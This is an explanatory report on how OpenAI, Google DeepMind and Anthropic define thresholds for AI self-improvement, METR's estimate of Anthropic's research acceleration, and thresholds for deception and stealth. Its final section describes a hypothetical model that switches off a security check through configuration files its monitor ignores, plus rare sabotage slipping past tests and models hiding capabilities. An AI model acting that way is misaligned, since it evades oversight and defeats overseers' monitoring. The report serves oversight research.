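OpenAI's first framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (December 2023), treated self-improvement as part of a broader category called Model Autonomy, which also included the ability to act independently for long periods and to survive and replicate. OpenAI separated these abilities in version 2, in April 2025, partly because it uses different evaluations for self-improvement. A model can be very good at improving training algorithms without being able to keep itself running on a rented server.

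OpenAI rates a model High for self-improvement if its impact is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with the researchers' situation in 2024. The fixed date matters because researchers have used increasingly capable AI tools since then. If OpenAI compared each model with the previous year's tools, a series of modest improvements could add up to a major change without any single model reaching High.

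The High level is based on how much help researchers get, which does not translate directly into a rate of progress. If OpenAI had 1,000 researchers, High would be like hiring 1,000 experienced engineers to help them. The engineers could write code and run experiments, but they would still need chips, and some would have to wait for them. OpenAI treats the level as a sign that self-improvement "may be beginning to accelerate" and as a deadline for making significant progress on the safety and security work it will need at Critical.

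OpenAI equates the Critical level with recursive self-improvement, which it also calls fully automated AI research. A model can reach Critical by passing either of two tests:

- The agent test, OpenAI's leading indicator, requires "a superhuman research-scientist agent". OpenAI does not specify which research tasks the agent must do or how far it must surpass people.
- The speed test, its lagging indicator, requires "generational" improvements in a fifth of the time they took in 2024, for several months.

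OpenAI gives the step from its o1 model to its o3 model as an example of a generation, and four weeks as an example of the faster pace. The faster pace takes a fifth of the time, so the example implies that a generation took about 20 weeks in 2024. Measuring elapsed time avoids having to estimate how hard people worked, but OpenAI still has to decide whether two improvements are equivalent. For example, the step from o1 to o3 may have brought larger gains in mathematics than in writing, while a later step does the reverse.

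The two tests could also miss a fully automated research programme. Suppose an AI system is exactly as good as OpenAI's researchers and much cheaper, so the company gives it all of their work, but a shortage of chips keeps progress at its 2024 speed. The system would not meet the agent test, because it is not superhuman, or the speed test, because progress has not accelerated. OpenAI's description of Critical as fully automated research seems to cover this case, but the two tests that define the level do not. The case is important for slow erosion of control because people would have handed over all of the research without any increase in speed to warn them.

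### Google DeepMind: actual use and full automation

Google's acceleration level applies when people have used a model to accelerate AI progress "substantially" compared with historical rates. Google does not specify how large the increase must be or which historical period it will use. A manager could therefore decide that a 50% increase is enough, or wait until the rate of progress triples.

The acceleration level is a lagging indicator because it depends on actual use. However capable a new model is, it cannot reach the level until staff have used it and the resulting progress has become visible. The advantage is that Google does not have to guess from test results how useful a model will be in real research. A model might do well on short programming tests, for example, but slow researchers down because they have to correct its work.

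Google also expects acceleration to come from systems of several models built into researchers' workflows. This is probably realistic, but it makes the threshold harder to apply. If one model proposes experiments, a second writes the code and a third checks the results, progress might accelerate substantially even though no single model could have caused it. Google would then have to decide whether all three had reached the threshold.

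A model reaches Google's automation level when it can do all the work of "any team of researchers" that Google has assigned to making AI more capable, at roughly the same total cost. "Any team" most naturally means every such team, but it could also mean at least one. On that second reading, a model might reach the level years earlier if a small team did unusually repetitive work. The cost condition can also delay the warning. A model that did a team's work for three times the price would satisfy Anthropic's cost limit but probably not Google's.

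Google has published four versions of its framework, in May 2024, February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026. The April 2026 version combines the section on AI research with a formerly exploratory section on misalignment. It adds a lower threshold for signs that a model might undermine control, and keeps the acceleration and automation levels for cases where the harm might be severe.

### The thresholds compared

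In the table, a test is leading if it can be triggered before research has accelerated, and lagging if it can be triggered only afterwards.

| Threshold | Trigger | Baseline | Number | Leading or lagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, replacement test | Models could replace all research scientists and engineers | Cost of those employees | Up to 5 times the cost | Leading |
| Anthropic, acceleration test | AI progress doubles, and AI is plausibly a substantial cause | The higher of two rates without significant AI help: the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate | 2 times the rate | Leading if expected, lagging if observed |
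| OpenAI, High | Impact equals an experienced engineer's help for every researcher | OpenAI's researchers in 2024 | One assistant each; no rate of progress | Leading for Critical, though the help itself may already have begun |
| OpenAI Critical, agent test | A superhuman research-scientist agent | Human research scientists | None | Leading |
| OpenAI Critical, speed test | A model causes a new generation in a fifth of the time, for several months | Equivalent progress in 2024 | 5 times the rate | Lagging |
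| Google, acceleration level | Use of a model has substantially accelerated AI progress | Historical rates | None | Lagging |
| Google, automation level | A model could fully automate any AI research team's work | Cost of the team | None; "approximately comparable" cost | Leading |

The same event could cross some of these thresholds but not others. If a developer's progress tripled because its staff had excellent AI tools, that would meet Anthropic's acceleration test and probably reach Google's acceleration level. It would not meet OpenAI's speed test, although the model might well have reached High. If AI took over all the research at human quality and comparable cost without speeding it up, that would meet Anthropic's replacement test and reach Google's automation level, but it would meet neither of OpenAI's Critical tests.

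Time also affects the baselines differently. OpenAI can keep comparing its progress with 2024. Google's "historical rates" could come to include years in which AI was already accelerating research, which would make later acceleration look more normal. Anthropic avoids this by excluding periods with significant help from AI, but by 2028 it would have to estimate how fast people could have advanced without tools they had used every day for several years.

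### A worked example

Suppose an index of AI capabilities rises by 15 points a year at baseline, and each point represents the same amount of progress. Suppose also that the fastest sustained rate without AI's help was 15 points a year, so that Anthropic's two baselines are equal. Anthropic's acceleration test is then met at 2 × 15 = 30 points a year, and OpenAI's speed test at 5 × 15 = 75 points a year. Google's acceleration level has no corresponding figure.

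If each company spends six months confirming the new rate, the index keeps rising while they wait.

| | Baseline | Anthropic's doubled rate | OpenAI's fivefold rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points a year | 15 | 30 | 75 |
| Points during six months of confirmation | 7.5 | 15 | 37.5 |
| Equivalent time at the baseline rate | 6 months | 1 year | 2.5 years |

Anthropic can declare the threshold met when it expects the doubling, without waiting for confirmation. OpenAI's speed test has no such provision, although its agent test might be met first.

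The table leaves out the progress made while research is speeding up. Suppose the rate climbs steadily from 15 to 75 points a year over 12 months, then stays there. After three months, it passes Anthropic's threshold of 30 points a year. If Anthropic waited another six months to be sure, it would raise the alarm in month 9, when the index had risen by about 28 points. The rate would reach OpenAI's threshold of 75 points a year only in month 12. If OpenAI also waited six months, it would raise the alarm in month 18, when the index had risen by 82.5 points, or five and a half years' worth of baseline progress. About two-thirds of that progress would happen between the two alarms.

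### Does OpenAI's speed test fire too late?

*OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* (May 2026) makes a similar criticism, arguing that the speed test would be met only after about three years' worth of progress. This estimate takes "several months" to mean six and assumes that research jumps straight from normal speed to five times that speed and stays there.

On those assumptions, six months at five times the normal speed would produce two and a half years' worth of progress. Three years' worth would take a little over seven months. If "several months" meant three, the total would be only one and a quarter years' worth. Six months' worth of progress would have happened at normal speed anyway, so a six-month wait adds only two years' worth.

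However, the assumption of a sudden jump favours OpenAI, because research would probably pass through twofold, threefold and fourfold speed on the way to fivefold, and the progress made during that time also counts. With a steady climb over 12 months, as in the example above, the total is five and a half years of progress. The critic also expects research to move quickly past fivefold speed to tenfold or twentyfold. At tenfold speed, six months of waiting would allow five years' worth of progress. "About three years" is therefore slightly too high on the essay's stated assumptions, but probably too low for what would happen in practice.

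The agent test may be more useful than the critic allows. The critic argues that it is met only when AI can already do research better than the best people, which is too late to act. But a company could discover that an agent was superhuman before giving it enough chips to transform the pace of research, and those weeks or months would be valuable. However, OpenAI names no benchmark or method for discovering this, so no one can yet rely on the test to give that warning.

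#### The best reply

OpenAI's best reply is that High is meant to give an earlier warning than Critical. OpenAI must halt development at Critical, and it would be reasonable to require stronger evidence for that than for tightening security. At least one outside commentator thinks OpenAI set High low enough. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 revision, says that models below High "aren't scary in this category".

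A fivefold increase is also easier to recognise than a doubling. The critic notes that Epoch, a research group that tracks trends in AI, is unsure how fast the algorithms for the first stage of training are improving. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, so the highest estimate is about three times the lowest. The critic concludes that this uncertainty might hide a fivefold acceleration. But a fivefold change is larger than that threefold range. Even if researchers compared two independent estimates that were both this uncertain, they could tell a fivefold difference from no change, while they might not be able to tell a doubling from no change. METR's November estimate for Anthropic shows the same pattern, since its range was too wide to show whether progress had doubled but lay far below five.

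This reply justifies a fivefold threshold, but not the lack of any threshold between High and Critical. A developer could go from giving every researcher an assistant to working at four times its 2024 speed without reaching another numerical threshold. The main safeguard OpenAI lists for self-improvement at High is stronger security, which protects a model from theft but does little to help people keep up with the research. A threshold at double or triple speed would fill much of this gap, and OpenAI could attach a less drastic response to it than a halt.

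#### Who measures, and with what

The critic also objects that OpenAI has not defined a generational improvement, explained how to compare two of them, or said how many months "several" means. Another objection is that OpenAI can adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparable system without comparable protection. OpenAI can do this only under certain conditions, which include publicly acknowledging the change and remaining more protective than the competitor.

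OpenAI also judges its own progress. According to *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, outside organisations helped to evaluate the biological and hacking abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 model, and Apollo Research tested it for sandbagging, but no outsider evaluated self-improvement. Later, on November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. That answers some of the criticism, but assessing whether a model behaves as intended doesn't measure how much it has accelerated research.

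As an alternative, the critic proposes that OpenAI halt development when METR's time horizon for its models passes two months, as judged by an independent body. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that it completes with a 50% success rate. The critic chose two months because a good researcher needs roughly that long to write a paper that a leading AI conference would accept. Unlike OpenAI's speed test, this proposal would let the company halt before research reached any particular speed.

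The proposal would still need to define "two months" more exactly. The critic estimates that, with the horizon doubling every three and a half months, developers have "roughly, hopefully, two years to prepare". Two years allows almost seven doublings, or about a 116-fold increase. If two months includes every hour on the calendar, the estimate implies a starting horizon of about 12.6 hours. But two months of ordinary working time is only about 350 hours, which models would reach from the same starting point in about 17 months, seven months sooner.

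On November 30, 2026, OpenAI proposed industry-wide capability limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text (News, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). If companies agreed on such a measure, they could use it to compare progress across periods. OpenAI would combine perplexity with other evaluations, and wants the first limit to focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model.

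Perplexity would be a poor basis for the existing speed test, though. InfoCom reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and that they miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published values with internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. If OpenAI relied on perplexity alone, it could also miss much of the progress in its own example of a generational improvement, because both models in that example, o1 and o3, are reasoning models.

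## Measuring research acceleration and judging whether the line was crossed

In autumn 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether its rate of progress had doubled. The main public evidence was a capability index, a single score that combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). By that measure, the change was so close to a doubling that the answer depended on which models and years the calculation included.

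### From test scores to a rate of progress

A single benchmark can't track progress for long, because models soon get nearly everything on it right. The research group Epoch designed an index that covers easy and hard benchmarks together, and Anthropic has its own version, called AECI, as Brinsa explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). In simplified form, the method gives every model a capability *C* and every benchmark a difficulty *D*, choosing the values that best fit all the test results. A model's expected score on a benchmark is then

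1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*C* − *D*)</sup>)

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and one more unit of capability raises that to 73%. A model four units above the difficulty scores 98.2%, so a fifth unit adds only about one percentage point, which chance variation can easily hide. The index therefore needs a steady supply of hard benchmarks. Anthropic's benchmarks are running out of room for higher scores, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

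To turn scores into a rate, analysts plot each model's score against its date. They fit one line to the models before a chosen date and another to the models after it, then divide the second slope by the first.

The choice of comparison period can greatly change the measured acceleration. Suppose the index of Marlow, the imaginary developer, gains 18 points in one year, 12 in the next and 28 in the third. The third year's rate is 2.3 times the second year's, 1.9 times the average of the first two and 1.6 times the first year's. Anthropic's policy limits this choice by including the fastest sustained rate among its baselines, but METR's main estimate uses the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025. If that was an unusually slow period for Anthropic, which METR considers possible, the estimate is too high.

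The estimate also depends on which models are included. A developer may use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. METR could date such models by the day most Anthropic employees got access to them. Three of the unreleased models in its analysis finished training between July and October 2026, The Indian Express reports, so an analysis of public releases alone would have missed the most recent progress. The newsletter thezvi notes that the estimated acceleration rose from about 1.7 times, in the documentation for one of Anthropic's Haiku models, to about 1.9 times with the newest internal models included.

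### What Anthropic concluded in February and August

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report argued that the risk of catastrophe from models automating research was very low. In a review that May, METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse answer options, and had counted one missing answer as a negative. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration well before full automation. METR based its agreement mostly on evidence from after the release of the model in question, Claude Opus 4.6, including METR's own tests, which indicated that the model could not do research in key fields.

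By August, tests of that kind had become less useful. Anthropic still called the risk from automated research low, but with less conviction, because its best task-based tests had saturated, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* on ai.rud.is (2026). The models scored near the top of those tests, so Anthropic could no longer point to many tasks they failed. Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code in the company's products, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports. Anthropic acknowledged that AI had made its research significantly faster, but did not believe AI had yet doubled its speed.

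Anthropic based this on leading indicators, which it said pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". Zinner reports that the company was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speedup in 2025, but thought its models had since been a key factor in sustaining it.

Anthropic sounded less certain in the private version of the report. Its central estimate was just below two, and it wrote that the overall acceleration might plausibly exceed two, although it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public wording was accurate, but readers could not have guessed from it that this figure was only 1.5% below two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

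In its review of the August report, METR concluded that catastrophic risk was low and that it was plausible Anthropic had crossed its threshold by July 15. These conclusions are compatible because the threshold is an early warning, which a developer can reach while its current models are still incapable of causing a catastrophe. METR did not claim that a crossing was likely, and most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by then.

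### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR based its review on a larger investigation published the same day, November 5. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the investigation from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined test scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount, internal surveys, the amount of code employees produced and spending on AI agents. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic withheld a small amount of information that it considered too sensitive.

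METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict checked their work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities research and safety work. The investigation therefore doesn't show whether safety work received a growing or shrinking share of resources as research accelerated.

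METR chose its own methods and reached its own conclusions, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could disclose where the redactions affected its findings and list the kinds of evidence missing, which included estimates of algorithmic progress and forecasts for future models. It warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Because readers can't see this evidence, they can't check whether they would have interpreted it as METR did.

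Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, defended the redactions. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what drove the speedup would be commercially damaging and would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. The second reason is serious, because faster research elsewhere would add to the danger that METR was investigating. Even so, the redactions left Anthropic in control of most of the evidence about whether it had crossed its own threshold.

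#### The estimate and its weak points

METR based its estimate of 1.9 times the previous rate (interval 1.5 to 2.8) on AECI scores alone. After also considering the redacted evidence, most of the team judged that the rate of progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, but METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

Brinsa explains that the interval allows for error in each model's score, but not for the choice of models. Different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well. By contrast, Rodriguez says in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast transcript about the report (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), that almost every version of the analysis showed progress at around twice the old rate. Both descriptions can be true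 if most results cluster near two, but the outlying results still matter because the threshold is exactly two.

Rodriguez also reports an objection from the philosopher Toby Ord. Anthropic trained Claude Mythos in a much larger run than its predecessors, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in capability. Ord calculates that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before after allowing for this jump.

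A one-time jump can make a trend look faster than it is. Suppose Marlow's index normally rises by 15 points a year, and it gains 29 points in the year after the chosen date. That is 1.9 times the usual rate, but if 8 of those points came from one exceptionally large model, the other 21 represent an acceleration of only 1.4 times. This matters for forecasting because the jump may not happen again the following year.

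METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, but this does not fully answer Ord. Compute can grow at the same average rate as before and still arrive in one unusually large step. The newer unreleased models are better evidence against his reading. If Mythos had been a one-off jump, later models should have returned to the old rate of improvement, but they made a lasting change look more plausible. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, adds that METR did not base its conclusion mainly on the test scores, which were just the part of the analysis that Anthropic left unredacted. That may well be right, but readers would have to give redacted evidence more weight than the scores they can see.

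METR's estimate is also open to challenge because it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later improvement. Alternatively, its rivals may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make Anthropic's progress look smaller than it is. According to Rodriguez, the economist Karthik Tadepalli examined public data expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but told readers he ended up convinced.

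| Basis of the estimate | Acceleration | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| One leading indicator in the private August report | 1.97 | Zinner |
| Index scores before the newest internal models | About 1.7 | thezvi |
| METR's main analysis of index scores | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Bot Mutiny |
| Other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 | Brinsa |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 | Bot Mutiny |
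| Ord's allowance for a one-off jump | About 1.4 | Rodriguez |
| METR's overall judgement, using redacted evidence too | About 2, possibly nearer 1.3 or 3 | Bot Mutiny |

All the index-based figures measure performance on tasks that a computer program or language model can grade. Chan and Huamani report METR's caveat that progress on messier work may not have accelerated as much (*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Researchers spend much of the day on such work, for example deciding which of ten ideas deserves a month of computing time. The index can also understate acceleration. Rodriguez points out that scores on mathematics tests have not accelerated much, even though AI has begun to solve famous open problems.

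### How much of the acceleration came from AI

Anthropic's threshold also depends on the cause of the acceleration, so METR considered causes other than AI. It ruled out faster growth in training compute. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration in late 2025, but METR doubted that they could explain why it lasted. The timing is also consistent with AI being the cause, since the acceleration began around when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours at a time.

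METR's best guess, which it called substantially uncertain, was that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind this estimate. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the largest factor. It is somewhat clearer that people were mainly using AI as an assistant, and that it could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though researchers described "signs of life".

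Suppose the rate of progress rose from 1 to 1.9. If AI caused 80% of that 0.9 increase, other factors caused the remaining 0.18, and the rate without AI would now be 1.18. Progress would then be only about 1.6 times as fast (1.9 divided by 1.18) as Anthropic could expect without AI, which is one of the two baselines its policy uses for the threshold. With AI's share still at 80%, the total rate would have to reach about 2.7 times the old one to be twice that baseline.

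This is a strict reading of the policy, and the calculation assumes that AI contributed little before October 2025. If AI was already helping before then, the rate without it would be lower and the true ratio higher. Anthropic also requires only that automation be a substantial cause of the doubling, which suggests it would accept some contribution from hiring or other factors. Still, METR's 1.9 and the policy's 2 use different baselines, so they are not directly comparable.

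#### Twelve times as productive

The investigation cites informal Slack polls in which Anthropic employees voted with emoji reactions. On average, they said the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, staff using Claude Mythos 5 had reported about half that. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. It had warned in its May review that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

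Even so, the poll results have a plausible explanation. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but that with AI they tried far more. However, a person who can set up ten experiments in an afternoon may still wait a week for the chips to run them, and all ten may fail.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, tries to work out how much productivity would have to rise for overall progress to double. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the unredacted report. She estimates that if training compute grows only at its old rate, algorithms would have to improve about two to three times as fast as before.

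Algorithmic progress in turn depends on researchers' labour and on the computing power they have for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so the pace of discovery is proportional to the square root of the product of labour and experimental compute. With compute unchanged, quadrupling labour doubles the pace. AI would therefore have to multiply researchers' labour by four to nine to make algorithms improve two to three times as fast. Because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, she raises her estimate of the current gain to about ten times, close to the 12 in the staff polls.

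Running her model in reverse shows that the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. If compute and algorithms originally contributed equally to progress, and we ignore the shortage of easy ideas, a 12-fold gain in labour makes algorithms improve about 3.5 times as fast and speeds up overall progress about 2.2 times. If staff overestimated their productivity gain threefold, the real gain was only fourfold, so algorithms would improve twice as fast and overall progress would be 1.5 times as fast. An overestimate of that size is quite possible in an emoji poll, and it would move Anthropic from above the threshold to well below it.

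### From "may imminently meet" to "met"

While METR was finishing its work, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which obliged it to describe its risks to investors. Zinner compares three versions of the relevant passage. In the first filing, on October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. On November 2, it added that this had already happened and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

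METR published its report three days later. On November 6, Cotra wrote that, from her reading of the report and Anthropic's policy, the company appeared to have already crossed the threshold. Within the week, Anthropic nearly agreed, but gave a different reason.

Anthropic published a technical document, called a system card, with its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2. In the card, dated November 9, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it filed its determination that the threshold was met, based partly on expected future models. It also deleted a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

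The two statements are compatible because the acceleration test allows for expected progress. Anthropic could believe that Mythos 5.2 had not caused a doubling but that its successors would. This was in one respect the more cautious approach, since Anthropic acknowledged in the filing that much of its evidence came from lagging indicators.

However, Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Its forecasts for future models were also among the evidence it redacted from METR's report. An outsider can examine METR's estimate of 1.9 and argue about jumps and baselines, but no comparable figure supporting the determination is public.

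McCandlish promised on November 5 that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where it stood against its policy. Anthropic also wrote in the Mythos 5.2 card that it planned to publish more soon on trends in acceleration. On November 12, Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic had also told the regulator that it was still assessing the data. To settle whether the determination was sound, the promised analysis would have to include at least some of the forecasts.

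### Why a threshold of two is hard to apply

If one treats METR's interval as a rough probability distribution, there is around a 40% chance that the true figure exceeds two. A company that declares the threshold met only when the evidence shows a doubling would not act on this estimate, while a company that acts unless the evidence rules out a doubling would. Anthropic's policy does not specify how much statistical confidence it requires, so the same data can support either decision.

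More data would narrow the uncertainty only slowly. If models arrive at regular intervals, the uncertainty in a trend's slope falls roughly in proportion to time to the power of 1.5. METR's interval extends 0.4 below its estimate of 1.9 and 0.9 above it. To tell 1.9 from 2, researchers would have to shrink both margins to less than 0.1, which means reducing the lower one at least fourfold and the upper one at least ninefold. Even if the rate stayed constant and the old rate were known exactly, that would take between about two and a half and four years of data after the change, and METR had one year. In two and a half years, a company progressing at nearly double speed would make almost five years' worth of progress at its earlier rate.

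In practice, the rate would probably not stay constant for that long. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, although its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation. It also noted signs that the acceleration might be increasing. If so, the index might soon be clearly past two, and there would be no need to distinguish 1.9 from 2. The disputed months would still matter, because an early warning is most useful then.

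A wider gap between threshold and evidence would make the decision easier. Under METR's estimate, a threshold of 1.3 would lie outside the interval, and Anthropic would have had little reason to debate the second decimal place. It could attach a modest response to that threshold, such as an outside review, and keep stronger measures for later. But a threshold of 1.3 would produce more false alarms, since METR said it would not be surprised if the true acceleration were far smaller than its best guess, in a range that includes 1.3.

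### The same evidence under OpenAI's and Google's thresholds

METR's assessment covers only Anthropic, but its findings can be compared with other companies' thresholds. They would be strong evidence that a model had reached OpenAI's High level but weak evidence that it had reached Critical, because a model that still needs people for the most important parts of training falls well short of a superhuman research scientist.

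Google would have to decide whether a near-doubling counts as "substantially" faster. The width of METR's interval would be less of a problem, because "substantially" sets no exact figure to compare it with. AI that mostly assists research teams, as it does at Anthropic, would not reach Google's automation level.

The Indian Express reports that OpenAI said it was "making strong progress" towards its goal of an AI researcher that could advance deep learning and alignment by March 2028. This implies that OpenAI did not think it had such a system yet, which is relevant to its agent test. But the target date doesn't show how much faster OpenAI's research has already become, which is what its speed test depends on. To estimate such a speedup, an evaluator would need records from OpenAI or Google much like those METR obtained from Anthropic.

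Public models are a poor substitute for those records. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) draw on METR's evaluations of public models and warn that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. At Anthropic, a lasting acceleration looked more likely than a single jump only after unreleased models were considered. If OpenAI or Google has a similar gap between its internal and public models, outsiders could test every release carefully and still not learn of a doubling until months after it began.

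## The thresholds for deception, sabotage and instrumental reasoning

The research thresholds could miss a model that is mediocre at research but good at hiding things from its overseers, so developers also need a threshold for models that could undermine human supervision. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all tried to write one. They rely mainly on a model's capabilities, because they can't reliably tell whether it would try to undermine supervision.

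### Why capability comes before intent

Google's first thresholds in this area were for instrumental reasoning, which means working out what intermediate steps, such as avoiding shutdown, would serve a goal. Suppose Marlow, the imaginary developer, asks a model to make a program run faster. The model works out that the program would run faster without a certain security check. It also notices that Marlow's monitoring software reads every change to the program but ignores the configuration files, where the model could switch the check off. The model needs situational awareness to discover how Marlow's systems are set up and form this plan. It then needs stealth, the ability to get around basic oversight, to carry the plan out.

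A good security engineer would notice the same gap and report it, so Marlow can't infer the model's intent from its ability to find the gap. Marlow could watch how the model behaves, but tests easily miss rare behaviour. If the model sabotages one task in 10,000, a test of 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of including no sabotage (0.9999<sup>1,000</sup> ≈ 0.90). Over a million real tasks, the same model will sabotage about 100. A model that recognises tests could pass even a much longer trial.

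Evidence about capability avoids this problem. If a model can't get past the monitoring even when testers tell it to try, its intentions matter much less. In version 2.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that a developer should be able to argue that a model is safe "even if the model were trying to meaningfully undermine human control".

A capability threshold can't distinguish a harmless model from a hostile one. As models improve, every leading model may cross the threshold, and developers would then have to base their case for safety on something else, such as monitoring, restricted access or evidence of good behaviour. Capability tests also fail if a model hides what it can do.

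### Google DeepMind's two levels

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, from February 2025, had two thresholds for what it called deceptive alignment, the risk that AI systems purposefully undermine human control. The company took no position on how likely this was.

A model reaches Instrumental Reasoning Level 1 when it has enough situational awareness and stealth that, "absent additional mitigations, we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Failing to rule this out is enough, even if nobody has shown that the model could do it. The level therefore depends on the tests as well as the model. Read literally, the definition implies that a company with poor tests should declare Level 1 earlier than a company with good ones, because it can rule out less.

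The safeguard for Level 1 was an automated monitor that reads a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering or acting. If Marlow's model wrote that nobody checks the configuration files, the monitor could alert someone before the model made the change.

At Level 2, the model has enough situational awareness and stealth that Google DeepMind can't detect or rule out a serious threat to human control, even while monitoring its outputs. The difference between the levels is whether monitoring still works. Google DeepMind planned to test this with control evaluations, in which testers play the adversary to see whether the safeguards hold. A developer could first argue that a model was too incapable to undermine control. Once that was no longer true, the developer could argue that a control evaluation had shown the monitoring to be adequate. If neither argument worked,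 the model had reached Level 2.

Suppose Marlow's testers hide 100 acts of sabotage in ordinary work and the monitor catches 98. A year later, they repeat the test with a newer model, and the same monitor catches only 60. The newer model may have reached Level 2 without being any better at deception, since a new training method might have made its written reasoning harder to follow. Google DeepMind did not specify what detection rate was good enough, and even 98% might be too low if a single successful act of sabotage would be irreversible.

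It also had no safeguard for Level 2 and left that to "future work", though its general rules allowed for pausing deployment or further development if the available safeguards might not be sufficient.

#### From an initial approach to an illustration

In version 3.0, from September 2025, Google kept both definitions almost unchanged but called them exploratory and "illustrative only". It left misalignment off its list of risk domains and recommended no security level for either threshold. It also set no acceptance criteria, which define when it considers a model's risk low enough for further development or deployment. The framework therefore had no rule for deciding whether Google could release a model that reached Level 2. Google also changed its description of monitoring from "an effective mitigation" in version 2.0 to "one possible mitigation".

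*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), Google DeepMind's announcement of version 3.0, described the levels as warnings of when a model "starts to think deceptively". This is misleading, because a model could reach Level 1 on ability alone, without ever having tried to deceive anyone.

The announcement also shows that Google had begun to address misalignment through its thresholds for AI research. Flynn and colleagues argued that models with strong research abilities might act without direction, and that companies would probably build such models into their own development work. Google therefore extended its safety reviews of advanced research models to cover large-scale internal use.

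### One tracked level replaces two critical ones

In version 3.1, from April 2026, Google replaced both levels with the Stealth and Situational Awareness Tracked Capability Level. Its definition is almost identical to that of Level 1, but it belongs to a lower tier. Level 1 was a Critical Capability Level, the tier for severe harm, while Tracked Capability Levels are for harm that is significant but not severe. Unlike Level 1, the new level has rules for what Google must do when a model fits the definition.

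#### What Google gained

Once a model reaches the new level, Google periodically assesses its residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards. Google may consider the model's capabilities and propensities as well as the company's defences. The assessments also cover high-risk internal deployments, in which Google staff use a model for work that could make severe harm possible, such as building security infrastructure or automating AI research. If the risk from internal use is unacceptable, Google adds safeguards such as chain-of-thought monitoring.

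Repeating the assessment matters because the way people use a model can change after its release. Suppose Marlow assesses a model in March, when it only suggests code, and by September the same model manages the passwords for the company's servers. The March assessment would not cover this new use, but one in October could. Repeated assessments therefore give Google's framework some ability to detect slow erosion, which the old levels lacked.

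*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of the research centre GovAI, welcomes the new tier because it addresses risks before they become severe, and recommends that other companies consider something similar.

#### What Google lost

Level 2 has no direct successor, so a model stealthy enough to defeat monitoring remains at the same tracked level as one that monitoring catches easily. Google might still notice the difference in a residual-risk assessment.

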